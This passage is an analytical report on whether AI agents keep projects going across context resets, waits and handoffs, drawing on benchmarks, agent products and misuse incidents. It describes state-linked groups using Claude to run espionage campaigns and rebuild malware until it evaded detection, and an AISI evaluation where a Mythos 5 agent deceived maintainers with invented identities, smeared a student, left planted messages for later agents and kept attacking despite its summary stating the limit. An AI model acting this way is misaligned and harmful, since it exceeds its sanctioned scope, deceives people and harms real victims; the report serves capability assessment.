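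A memory that only adds entries can have the same problem, since it keeps old values beside the new ones. But adding isn't always worse than overwriting. *AMBER* found that an append-only memory helped agents avoid repeating errors. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes agents that never removed corrected claims from their notes but could resolve contradictions by checking a separate log of the game. Append-only memory seems safest when the agent can tell which entry is current or can check outside its notes.

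### Retrieved but ignored

In MERIT's tests of revised facts, the search returned the correct, latest value in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30. In the other 25 (45%), the agent apparently didn't use it. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because an audit of 100 cases found that the automated scoring sometimes missed a value the agent had used in a different format, but never credited the agent with using a value it hadn't.

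Agents also seem more reliable when asked directly about what they remember than they are in practice. Zhu and colleagues replaced direct questions about facts with requests that depended on the same facts, such as writing an email to "my gym". Accuracy fell across the memory systems and scenarios they tested. The failed replies were usually finished-looking drafts with the needed detail missing or wrong, and only a minority asked the user for it.

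Sometimes an agent remembers something but chooses not to act on it. When Mishra and Mishra tested Claude Opus 4.8 with the full history, it completed 75% of the tasks with revised refunds, while the three main models completed all of them. Opus quoted the right amount but declined to pay it, because the only evidence of approval was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had claimed. A simple success score would count this as a memory failure, though it looks more like caution.

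### When the missing item is an instruction

An agent forgetting a limit on what it may do is different from forgetting a fact, because the project may appear to go better without the limit. An agent that forgets which machines are out of bounds has more ways to finish its task, so a test that scores only completion would miss the loss or even reward it. Summaries can easily omit a limit because it may seem irrelevant until the agent is about to break it.

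In a 2026 case, an OpenAI agent whose context was reset in the middle of a task "pursued an unrelated malicious email task" and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing email, but never ran them. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes the entry, dated October 17, from OpenAI's reports on its own agents. The timing suggests that the reset contributed, but the account doesn't establish which instruction the agent had lost. Because the case involved a reset, it also isn't a confirmed case of a summary dropping a limit. Zava recommends reloading the task and its permissions after every reset or compaction, before the agent can use a tool again.

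Agents can also obey limits that no longer apply. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested models whose memory contained a restriction that a newer record had withdrawn. The models could inspect only some of the sources behind their memories, and they often relied on the old restriction without checking it. Simple rules about which memories to check restored accurate decisions.

### A simple model of many boundaries

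In the earlier estimate for the simulated intrusion, boundaries were independent and any loss ended the project. On those assumptions, a project survives n boundaries with probability rⁿ, where r is the chance that one boundary preserves everything essential. If r is 0.98, the project has about a 55% chance of surviving 30 boundaries.

Now suppose the agent notices and repairs a share c of its losses before they do any harm. The chance of an unrepaired loss at each boundary is (1 − r)(1 − c), so the chance of surviving all of them is:

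[1 − (1 − r)(1 − c)]ⁿ

With r = 0.98 and c = 0.90, the chance of an unrepaired loss is 0.2% per boundary, and the project survives about 94% of the time. Repair can matter more than preventing losses in the first place:

| Chance that a boundary preserves everything | No repair | 15% repaired | 55% repaired | 90% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
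| 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.86 |

An agent that loses something at 5% of session boundaries but repairs 90% of the losses is left with fewer losses than one that loses something at 2% and repairs half of them.

A repair rate of 90% seems plausible mainly for losses that the environment exposes, which excludes most forgotten limits. In the chains of handover notes, a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% to 15% of the time, and writers corrected wrong facts 16% to 20% of the time. No agent had ever learned some of the missing facts, so the first figure isn't a pure measure of repair. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) cites work in which the best models noticed an invalid memory about 55% of the time.

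Most studies track individual facts, which also makes it easy to overestimate r. In AgingBench, GPT-6 Luna's running summary lost 56% of the facts by session 50. If those losses were spread evenly over roughly 45 boundaries, each fact had about a 98% chance of surviving each boundary. For a project that depends on ten such facts, each lost independently, r is only about 0.82, and without repair the project will almost certainly lose something essential within 30 boundaries. Claude Haiku 5.5's self-managed notes lost 1% of the facts, so on the same assumptions all ten would survive more than 90% of the time.

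### How well do the studies fit the model?

The assumption of independence doesn't hold very well. Chen and colleagues' results show that r changes during a project, and in opposite directions depending on whether progress is stored in the conversation or in files. Using a single average ignores this change and tends to underestimate how many long projects survive. If half of all projects never lose anything and the other half have an r of 0.96, the average r is 0.98, but about 65% of projects survive 30 boundaries, compared with the 55% the model predicts.

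Other results suggest that the model overestimates how well agents repair errors. In the handover study, agents repeated a wrong statement in the next note 49% to 60% of the time, so one error can affect several sessions. Agents may also check their work less as a task goes on. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis projects, found that agents took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early in it, and relied more on what they had already built. Early errors may therefore become harder to find as more work depends on them.

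Losses also cluster around changes in the environment. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested 20 models in 18 environments. Performance improved as the agents gained experience, then dropped when the environment changed. In the simulated intrusion, the few boundaries that follow a long wait or a network change may deserve more attention than the many routine resets.

The model also leaves out the benefits a reset sometimes has. In *LongDS-Bench*, the researchers reset the agent's working environment once during a task. This hurt agents that had been doing well and helped those that had been doing badly, presumably because it removed accumulated mistakes. Froger and colleagues found a similar problem in *No Reset*, according to Voss (2026) in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*. They turned two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in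 which conversation history, memory, files and earlier actions all carried over. Agents became less reliable as old context and errors accumulated, and training them on task sequences helped. Voss doesn't say how large the decline was, so the result can't be used to set r.

Carrying state forward was more useful in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which ran the same research tasks with and without persistent state. On average, all five agents reached good solutions sooner when they kept their state, though the effect on their final results varied a lot between agents and types of task. *XferAgent* (2026), however, found that on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna did worse with every competing memory method than with no memory, and better only with the paper's own method.

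So rⁿ is best used to see how small losses add up and how much repair could help. The studies don't support using it to predict the success rate of a real 30-boundary project.

### Recall, action and harmful projects

RealMem and most of AgingBench measure answers in conversation. Their results are better evidence about storage, such as whether a long summary will still contain an early finding, than about what an agent will do. MERIT, Momento, CompAct-Bench and the work by Froger and colleagues measure whether agents complete tasks, which is closer to what a capability assessment needs. But the tasks are ordinary ones, such as refunds, reservations and software repairs, and the users are cooperative.

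As in the software tasks, some of the progress in an intrusion project persists in the environment. An agent that loses its notes may still find files it has collected or access it has gained, so the loss should do less harm than the web-research results suggest. However, the target may change between sessions, and a defender who notices the agent has a reason to change it. The researchers planned the changes to the environments in these studies, so the results offer little evidence about how well agents keep up with an opponent.

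An agent that repeats a failed attempt wastes a few actions in a web benchmark, but an intruder that does so could lose all its access. An agent that forgets at the same rate in both settings could therefore do much worse in a harmful project than we would expect from its benchmark score. Looking things up again is also riskier when each lookup leaves a trace.

A capable attacker, however, would use a better memory system than average. They could pick the best available model, tell it exactly what to record, and keep a complete log for it to consult. For assessing what such an attacker could achieve, the 1% loss with Claude Haiku 5.5's own notes is more relevant than the 97% loss with a badly suited memory on the same benchmark.

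Safety training may also make it harder to carry a project across sessions. The refusals by Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that a model may question work it accepted in an earlier session, especially if the notes don't show who authorised it. A harmful project would then risk refusal, as well as loss of state, each time a new session starts. This evidence comes from 50 episodes per memory setting with one model, all about refunds, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no such reluctance on the same tasks.

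## Can agents carry one project through days or weeks, with waits and handoffs?

Agents can now work alone for days on a large software project with a clear specification. There is weaker evidence that they can carry a project through long waits, and very little on how well they take over half-finished work from someone else. The simulated intrusion involves context resets, long waits and a change of operator. The best public evidence comes from projects with harmless aims, such as rebuilding software or running a vending machine business.

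### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode tests how large a software project an agent can complete on its own. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, developed it with METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, and presented the full benchmark in June 2026. The agent has to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. It can run the original on any input and see the output, and it has documentation and example inputs, but it can't read the source code or use the internet. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics.

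Each program has hundreds to thousands of test cases, and the agent solves a task only if its program's output matches the original's on every one. The agent never sees some of the tests (34% on average), so it can't pass just by storing a table of expected answers. Epoch AI also scores the code in a separate environment without the original program, so the code can't secretly call it.

The agent works in a basic harness with a command line, a text editor, compaction for long runs, and a tool that scores its code on the visible tests without ending the session.

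MirrorCode gives agents a much larger budget than usual. Many software benchmarks allow $1 to $10 per task, with runs that last minutes or at most hours, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The original MirrorCode study set no time limit and allowed a billion tokens per attempt on all but the large programs. One run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. The current leaderboard allows ten billion tokens but only seven days, so that run would now exceed the time limit.

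In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. Even the best rebuilt versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, so they don't count as solutions under the benchmark's strict rule, though Epoch AI considers them near-perfect.

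The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%. All the tested models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt a large one, so the 19-day run probably failed too. The models' developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones, so these scores are weak evidence about whether current models can rebuild the large programs.

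When a run fails, the new program typically still passes at least 90% of the tests. The agent therefore seems more likely to have missed some details than to have lost track of the project, which would presumably have left whole commands unwritten. The pass rate doesn't explain why the details are missing. The agent may never have tried the right input, or it may have learned something early on and lost it in a compaction.

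The models had probably seen the original source code in training, since most of the targets are open-source programs. Epoch AI screened the programs for memorisation. Agents rebuilt some that passed the screen and failed on others that showed signs of memorisation. Epoch AI concluded that memorisation didn't dominate the results but may have contributed. The tasks may also not represent other work well. In a comment on the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, someone who appears to work at METR wrote that MirrorCode had turned out to be less representative of METR's existing tasks than they wanted.

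MirrorCode also makes it easy to keep track of a project's state. The agent can run the visible tests at any time to check its progress. The original program produces the same output on day 19 as on day 1, so an agent that forgets a finding can usually run the program again. *Long-running Agents* mentions a model that brings back a bug it fixed nine turns earlier, and MirrorCode's tests would often expose such a bug. The agent also doesn't have to handle late replies, changing requirements or files that someone else edited overnight.

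### Elapsed time and working time

An estimate in weeks of human work measures a project's size, not how long it lasts. A person rebuilding gotree would stop every evening and resume the next morning. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours without such breaks. Even in unbroken runs, time is a poor guide to the amount of work. The gotree run cost about $18 an hour and the 19-day run less than $6 an hour, though they may have used models with different prices.

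Other projects need little work but take a long time. Suppose the owners of a block of flats ask an agent to arrange a new boiler:

| Day | What happens | Agent's working time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent asks three firms for quotes | 15 minutes |
| 4 | Two quotes are in, each valid for 14 days; the agent reminds the third firm | 5 minutes |
| 8 | The third quote arrives; the agent compares all three for the owners | 20 minutes |
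| 15 | The owners postpone their vote by a week | 5 minutes |
| 22 | They choose a quote that expired on day 18; the agent asks the firm to renew it | 10 minutes |
| 24 | The firm raises its price; the agent asks the owners to approve it | 5 minutes |
| 26 | The owners agree and the agent books the work | 10 minutes |

In this invented example, the agent works for 70 minutes over 26 days, or about 0.2% of the time. The whole project might use 300,000 tokens, which would fit in a one-million-token window, so the harness might never have to compact the context.

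The project can still fail. On day 4, something has to start the agent, which then has to notice that a quote is missing. On day 22, it has to notice that the chosen quote has expired. The full text of the quote is still in its context, so perfect recall won't help unless the agent compares the dates.

The agent also needs the current date and time, because an unchanged context doesn't show whether the harness paused the agent for a minute or a month. The harness has to supply them, or the agent has to look them up. A test that finishes in one afternoon may never reveal whether the agent would look them up.

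The number of tokens an agent uses while waiting depends on what wakes it. Suppose a wait lasts 14 days and each look at the inbox uses 5,000 tokens. Checking every two minutes would use about 50 million tokens, checking every hour about 1.7 million, and checking once a day 70,000. With daily checks, a reply could sit unread for almost a day. A harness that starts the agent whenever an email arrives uses even less, but the third firm's silence on day 4 wouldn't trigger it, so the agent needs a deadline as well.

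So a well-designed harness probably won't use many resources while it waits. In the boiler project, the hard part is deciding what to wait for and when to stop waiting.

### Resuming after an interruption

Compaction is a mild form of interruption. It happens at a point set by the harness, the summary is fresh, and the files are as the agent left them. A crash, however, can come in the middle of an action. If the connection drops while the agent is emailing a heating firm, the next session has to find out whether the email was sent. A second email would be awkward, but a second payment could be a serious mistake. Running a software test twice usually does no harm, so agents have little reason to be careful about repeating actions in a coding benchmark.

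MirrorCode resembles the software tasks in *CompAct-Bench*, where much of an agent's progress survived in the code. Epoch AI runs each leaderboard task three times under the same conditions, which gives some idea of how much results vary but doesn't measure the loss from resets. Measuring that loss would take a second set of runs in which the harness stopped the agent partway through and restarted it with an empty context.

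Live deployments have more realistic interruptions, but no matched runs without interruptions for comparison. In the AI Village, a long-running public experiment, agents built on models from several companies work together on open-ended goals. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that they use their Google and GitHub accounts to leave messages for future versions of themselves, including lessons learned, handoff notes and poems. Agents with ordinary online accounts can evidently create their own external state. But the notes alone don't show how often a later session found the right one, or how much worse it would have done without it.

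### Waiting for an event or a reply

The best-known tests of waiting come from Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company. In its Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business and orders stock that arrives days later in simulated time.

In the original version, from 2025, every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. The Decoder reported that an agent typically believed an order had arrived when it hadn't, then either repeated itself or gave up. The size of the context window made no difference. The models are now old, but the result suggests that agents can lose track of an outstanding order even when they have room to remember it.

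Vending-Bench 2 is harder. The agent runs the business for a simulated year, managing stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and paying daily fees. A run involves many millions of tokens. Some suppliers are adversarial, and deliveries can be late or fail, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent therefore has to notice when a delivery is overdue while running the rest of the business.

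The benchmark's main score is an average over five runs, so it measures only roughly how well an agent handles waits. An agent that forgets one order and recovers may lose only a little money. The average can also hide a single disastrous run, which might be the most informative of the five.

More recent models have completed a simulated year against competitors. In a simulation that Andon Labs reported in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

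GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price in that test but soon sold below it. The agent more likely changed its strategy than forgot the minimum, since little time had passed and lower prices can win customers. A tester who saw only the prices couldn't tell which had happened.

The simulated clock makes these tests practical to run, but it removes part of the problem. A delivery that takes four simulated days can arrive seconds later in real time. Nobody has to shut the agent down and restart it at the right moment, and real suppliers and prices don't change in the meantime. An agent could do well on Vending-Bench 2 and still never follow up on a real order because its harness didn't restart it.

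Andon Labs has also tried real businesses. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, company co-founder Petersson (2026) described the move to real cafes, shops and radio stations, and how their operating histories can become repeatable tests. Such a test could include the delays that actually happened. However, the history wouldn't show how a supplier would have answered an email that nobody sent, so the test would still need some invented replies.

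There seems to be no good public test in which an agent stops, real time passes, something wakes it, and it has to work out what has changed. The evidence on waiting comes mainly from simulated businesses and product demonstrations.

### Taking over someone else's work

An agent that resumes its own project at least gets notes from a predecessor with similar habits. Notes from another person or a different model may leave out something the writer thought was obvious. An agent taking over a project from them also has to judge how far to trust work it can't ask anyone about.

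The clearest measurements come from the study of handover notes described earlier, in which agents often repeated their predecessors' mistakes. In a real handover, an agent would usually also have half-finished work to inspect, which should help.

The same problem occurs in the AI Village, a less controlled setting, where one agent can invent a fact and others can then record it and base decisions on it. Asterisk quotes one of the agents, GPT-5.4, as writing that a stale note "bends shared understanding for everyone who reads it later". When several agents rely on the same note, their agreement isn't independent evidence that the note is right.

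Handoffs from people to agents are even harder to assess. Software benchmarks regularly place an agent in code that other people wrote, but the task description specifies what to fix. The agent therefore avoids much of the difficulty of a handoff, which is working out what its predecessor was trying to do, what they had promised and why they had left something unfinished. Neither MirrorCode nor Vending-Bench 2 involves this kind of takeover. A good public test would give one agent a person's unfinished project and compare it with an agent that had done the work from the start, but no such test appears to be in common use.

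Some products avoid the problem by keeping the same agent when the people around it change. OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that users can reach through ChatGPT, Slack or Teams. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that a user can start a project in ChatGPT and pass it to colleagues in Slack without briefing the agent again, because the agent keeps its context across channels. This could make a change of operator much easier. The new people would still have to learn the project's history, but they could ask the agent about it.

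A successor also needs access to the right systems. OpenAI has previewed specialist agents that employers can give an identity and credentials for one defined job, such as processing invoices. That should make replacing the person in charge simpler, because the agent's access doesn't depend on that person's account. It doesn't show how well the agent would explain its earlier decisions to a new manager.

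### Products that keep agents running or wake them up

By late 2026, users could keep an agent going without building their own harness. OpenAI alone offered several ways to do this.

The simplest approach is a loop, such as the goal command that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. According to Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, the agent keeps going until it either judges that it has reached the goal or uses up its token budget. The software adds further instructions at the end of each turn. Because the agent decides when it has finished, it could still stop too early, as the coding agents described earlier did.

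This feature, Goal Mode, became generally available on 21 May. *Codex CLI v0.133* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that users can pause and resume a goal, and that Codex can pursue it for hours or days and across sessions. A month later, OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* (2026) promoted Codex as a workspace that preserves context over long projects. It also covered when human oversight is most valuable, so OpenAI wasn't suggesting that users leave these projects entirely unattended.

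A loop suits work the agent can do immediately, but a schedule or trigger is more useful for a project that has to wait. ChatGPT got a central page for scheduled tasks in June (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*). Workspace agents, which OpenAI introduced as a research preview for teams, run in the cloud while the user is away. Users can schedule them or have them respond to requests in Slack (Neowin, *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT*).

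Dots, which OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, combine these approaches. Each dot has its own cloud computer, and a user can give it a continuing responsibility instead of a single task. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as searching for flats that fit a budget and noticing that a recently bought television has dropped in price. For the television, the dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

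That approval is another wait. One early tester's agent noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his permission to send it. Safeguards like this make an agent's work less continuous, because a project that could run overnight may stop until someone wakes up and answers. When a dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help, but it can only read the owner's apps, not send messages or change anything.

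OpenAI's examples show what Dots can do, but they don't include success rates for assignments that last weeks, and the company warns that the agents can make mistakes. Dots are therefore better evidence that persistent agents are available than that they are reliable.

They became widely available quickly. At launch, a personal account needed a ChatGPT Pro subscription, which starts at $100. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots worldwide to Plus, a cheaper plan (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses, which could help them keep track of replies. Meta released a similar agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September, and most of its uses are free.

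OpenAI has also been working on a Persistent mode for Codex. In August, WIRED found references to it in Codex's code, in the menu for choosing how much computing effort a model spends. Codex would "continue working until put to sleep", according to the WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026). The agent's instructions are to create follow-up tasks for itself, work on them across sessions and use what it knows about the user to choose what to do next. It can also message the user unprompted, but only sparingly.

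*Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said OpenAI was testing the mode and had "no immediate plans to launch it". It apparently still hadn't launched by early December 2026.

| Product | What keeps the agent going | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Goal Mode | A loop that ends when the agent judges the goal complete or the budget runs out | Generally available since May |
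| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | A schedule | Available, with a central page since June |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | A schedule or an incoming request | Introduced as a research preview |
| Dots | Continuing responsibilities, plus a search for useful work when idle | Available on Plus, Pro and business plans |
| Codex Persistent mode | The agent's own follow-up tasks, until the user puts it to sleep | In testing in August; apparently unreleased |

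Goal Mode could already run for days, so a longer running time isn't the main novelty of Persistent mode, although WIRED contrasted it with existing settings that stop after minutes or hours, even if the task is unfinished. In Goal Mode, the user sets the goal and the work ends when the agent judges it complete. In Persistent mode, the agent would also choose further tasks, which makes it harder to tell when a project is over or whether the agent is still doing what the user originally wanted. The instructions give the agent no extra permissions in Persistent mode and require the user's approval before it changes anything outside the user's own system.

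## What do real incidents show about persistence in harmful projects?

In most of the tests and products described so far, users cooperate and nobody tries to stop the agent. In a harmful project, victims change passwords, AI companies ban accounts, and someone may eventually notice the project and shut it down. Published incidents offer some evidence of how well project state survives these conditions. AI companies have described campaigns in which people misused their models. In the summer of 2026, testers and developers disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations during evaluations without being told to.

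### GTG-1002, an espionage campaign from 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). They ran Claude Code inside their own framework, which split each attack into small technical tasks for Claude sub-agents.

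Anthropic doesn't give the campaign's total length, but it reports that Claude kept its working context across sessions spanning several days, and that the operators could resume without reconstructing progress by hand. The framework's control software tracked the stage of each attack and combined results from different sessions. Claude also kept structured text files on what it had found, what it had taken and how far each attack had got, which helped operators hand work to one another and resume after interruptions. The group apparently also passed its access to other teams once the first intrusions had served their purpose.

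A real campaign got through interruptions and changes of operator, two of the difficulties in the simulated intrusion. Claude's contribution is less clear. In one passage of its report, Anthropic credits Claude with maintaining the context, and in another it credits the control software with maintaining the state of the attack. Both may be true, since Claude could have written the records while the software selected which ones to show it next. But the report doesn't show how Claude would have managed with only the files.

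Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, judging by the pace, volume and pattern of its requests. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions, such as when to move from reconnaissance to an attack, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes.

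These figures measure labour, not what kept the project going between phases. Someone who spends ten minutes reading a summary before each new phase may do a small share of the work but still do much to keep the project going.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. False findings could be especially damaging in a long project, because the handover study found that agents tend to repeat errors from earlier notes. Anthropic doesn't report whether any of Claude's false findings spread from one session to the next.

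Persistence also helped to end the campaign, because an agent that works for days gives its provider more activity to notice. The operators had persuaded Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, but Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

### Campaign memory and agents that run unattended

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The clearest example of saved project state is GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations and also researched software flaws, developed malware and collected intelligence.

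The group saved target lists, stolen credentials, the status of its operations and standing instructions between sessions, so it could resume in the middle of a campaign. These records cover much of the project state in the simulated intrusion. Anthropic doesn't mention a record of failed attempts, though it may have left this out.

Some of the work continued while the operators were away. Thirteen agents collected material on a schedule from websites, including public US military and government sites. A separate reconnaissance process saved each round's findings to a shared memory and used them to add targets for the next round. Another process searched for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible ones in one month.

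This automation is impressive, but not all of it requires much persistence from the model. An agent that collects web pages every morning can start from the same instructions each time, and a failure one day needn't affect the next day's work. The agents that looked for flaws could test their ideas on laboratory copies of the equipment, which gave them clear feedback, much as the original programs do in MirrorCode. The operators were more directly involved in the intrusions, where mistakes are harder to undo.

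GTG-20006, a group Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, had agents respond to an opponent, which few tests of persistence require. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the group's targets. Agents monitored whether security products detected the group's tools. If a product flagged one, they repeatedly modified and rebuilt it until it passed. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. People mainly adjusted the instruction files behind these workflows, although they still made each targeting decision.

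The rebuilding loop keeps a project going after a setback that might once have delayed the group by weeks. It needs little memory, because an agent that has forgotten every earlier round can still tell what to do next from whether a security product flags its tool. A defender who noticed the intruders and quietly watched them would be harder to deal with, because the agent would see no sign that the situation had changed.

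Anthropic warns that attackers who automate this loop could, "at least in theory", get past detection faster than defenders can update it. It doesn't report how often the rebuilt tools worked, how long they stayed undetected, or how long either campaign lasted in total.

### Long campaigns and repeated sessions

The same report includes several smaller operations with more specific information about their length:

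| Case | Reported length | What carried the work forward | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50029, a lone hacktivist | A month | A framework for managing sub-agents, and a rotating supply of stolen access keys | One person ran a campaign against 42 tracked targets |
| GTG-50020, a financially motivated intruder | About four days for attacks on roughly thirty AI companies | In one workflow, a scope file for each target and a report that grew with each round | Set the scope for each target |
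| GTG-84002, a political influence operation | Hundreds of sessions | A master file that gave the agent the same mission each time | One person managed five lines of activity |
| GTG-84006, another influence operation | Not given | Memory files with approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts | Updated the files; a committee approved output |

The number of sessions is a poor measure of persistence unless we also know how much each session depended on the last. GTG-84002 involved hundreds of sessions, compared with 31 in the simulated intrusion, but its master file mostly preserved a goal, which the software could supply again in every session. If one session produced a poor article, the next could still produce a good one, whereas later steps in an intrusion depend on earlier ones.

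Anthropic reports that several agent frameworks ran against multiple victims for hours or days with little human supervision, citing GTG-50029, GTG-50020 and data thieves it calls GTG-50014. It also reports that people directed every step of several of the most serious breaches. An operation can therefore do great harm even if the agent has almost no persistence of its own.

Harmful projects can also lose access to the model suddenly, which rarely happens to ordinary projects. The hacktivist rotated stolen keys, partly to blend in with their owners' traffic. One of the data thieves used a single stolen key for about three weeks. Another operator, who mass-produced false news, rotated through 29 Claude accounts. If the project records are on the operator's own computer, banning an account interrupts the work but leaves the records intact, so an agent on a new account can read them.

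### Biological work over several weeks

Anthropic describes five cases in which researchers used its models for biological work that could help with either medicine or weapons. It doesn't claim they intended harm. The cases are still useful evidence on persistence, because a harmful biological project would probably also involve long periods of planning and laboratory work.

In the clearest case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and switched to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic deprecated the older model. The project continued after the switch, presumably because the researcher knew how far it had progressed and kept the results. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical and that the plan was at a very early stage.

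A high message count doesn't necessarily mean that an account is being used for one large project. In another case, a reseller's account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, but more than a dozen unrelated customers were using it. One of them had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for research on pox viruses in about an hour.

Bans didn't reliably stop the work either. In May 2026, Anthropic banned accounts linked to a platform that served life scientists in regions where Claude isn't available. The operator regained access within days and modified the service to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models. Research on one virus continued in the meantime. The scientists and the platform kept the work going. Anthropic doesn't describe any biological case in which an agent carried a project forward on its own.

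### The AISI incident of July 2026

Operators may have done much of the remembering in those misuse cases, but they did much less of it in the incidents during evaluations. From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents under test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

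AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which isn't available to the general public, took 17 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Most of the actions came from one sustained effort. A Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to persuade one of them to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a student in Texas warned that the code was malicious, and the agent used a second account to discredit him.

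Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline of this run, up to 34.5 hours, from AISI's technical report. The agent had to deal with people whose replies it couldn't control, and it revised its plan when they objected. Many of its commitments were visible online as accounts, messages and a proposed code change. The run was therefore closer to a real project than a simulated year of vending, although it was much shorter than the three weeks in the simulated intrusion.

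The project also spread beyond a single run. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and other material. AISI reports that later agents found and used them. In a second-hand account, Noqta adds that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent used an access token that another agent had left exposed. Each run was supposed to be a separate attempt, and nobody had designed a way to pass work between them. Later agents could still build on earlier runs without remembering them, because earlier agents had left material on the internet.

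Such a memory can also contain planted information. The timeline Willison reproduces includes a fake automated message, meant for the next AI agent, with the false claim that the malicious change was approved and ready to be added. An agent that trusted the message would have continued the project based on false information.

AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record. The evidence on what the agents did is therefore unusually good, but it's weaker on how often other agents would do the same. AISI stresses that it saw only a few events, under very specific conditions. Some instructions were also misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. But agents sometimes behaved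 this way even with the right instructions.

### What happened when AISI edited the agent's summary

The original evaluation used compaction, so AISI could test how information carried over in a summary affected the agent. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) summarised the run up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then added evidence to the summary that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns in a simulated environment, where it couldn't harm anyone.

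After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even after 16 edits, it continued the attack in every observed run. A section explicitly telling it not to attack was then added, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The summary had preserved the relevant limit and the model could state it, but the model didn't follow it when choosing its next action. A recall test would probably have missed this problem. MERIT found something similar with refunds, where agents sometimes retrieved the right amount and didn't use it, though the consequences here were much worse. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", looking for reasons to continue its task. As the task went on, it also became more likely to describe the maintainer as simulated,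 although the evidence didn't support this.

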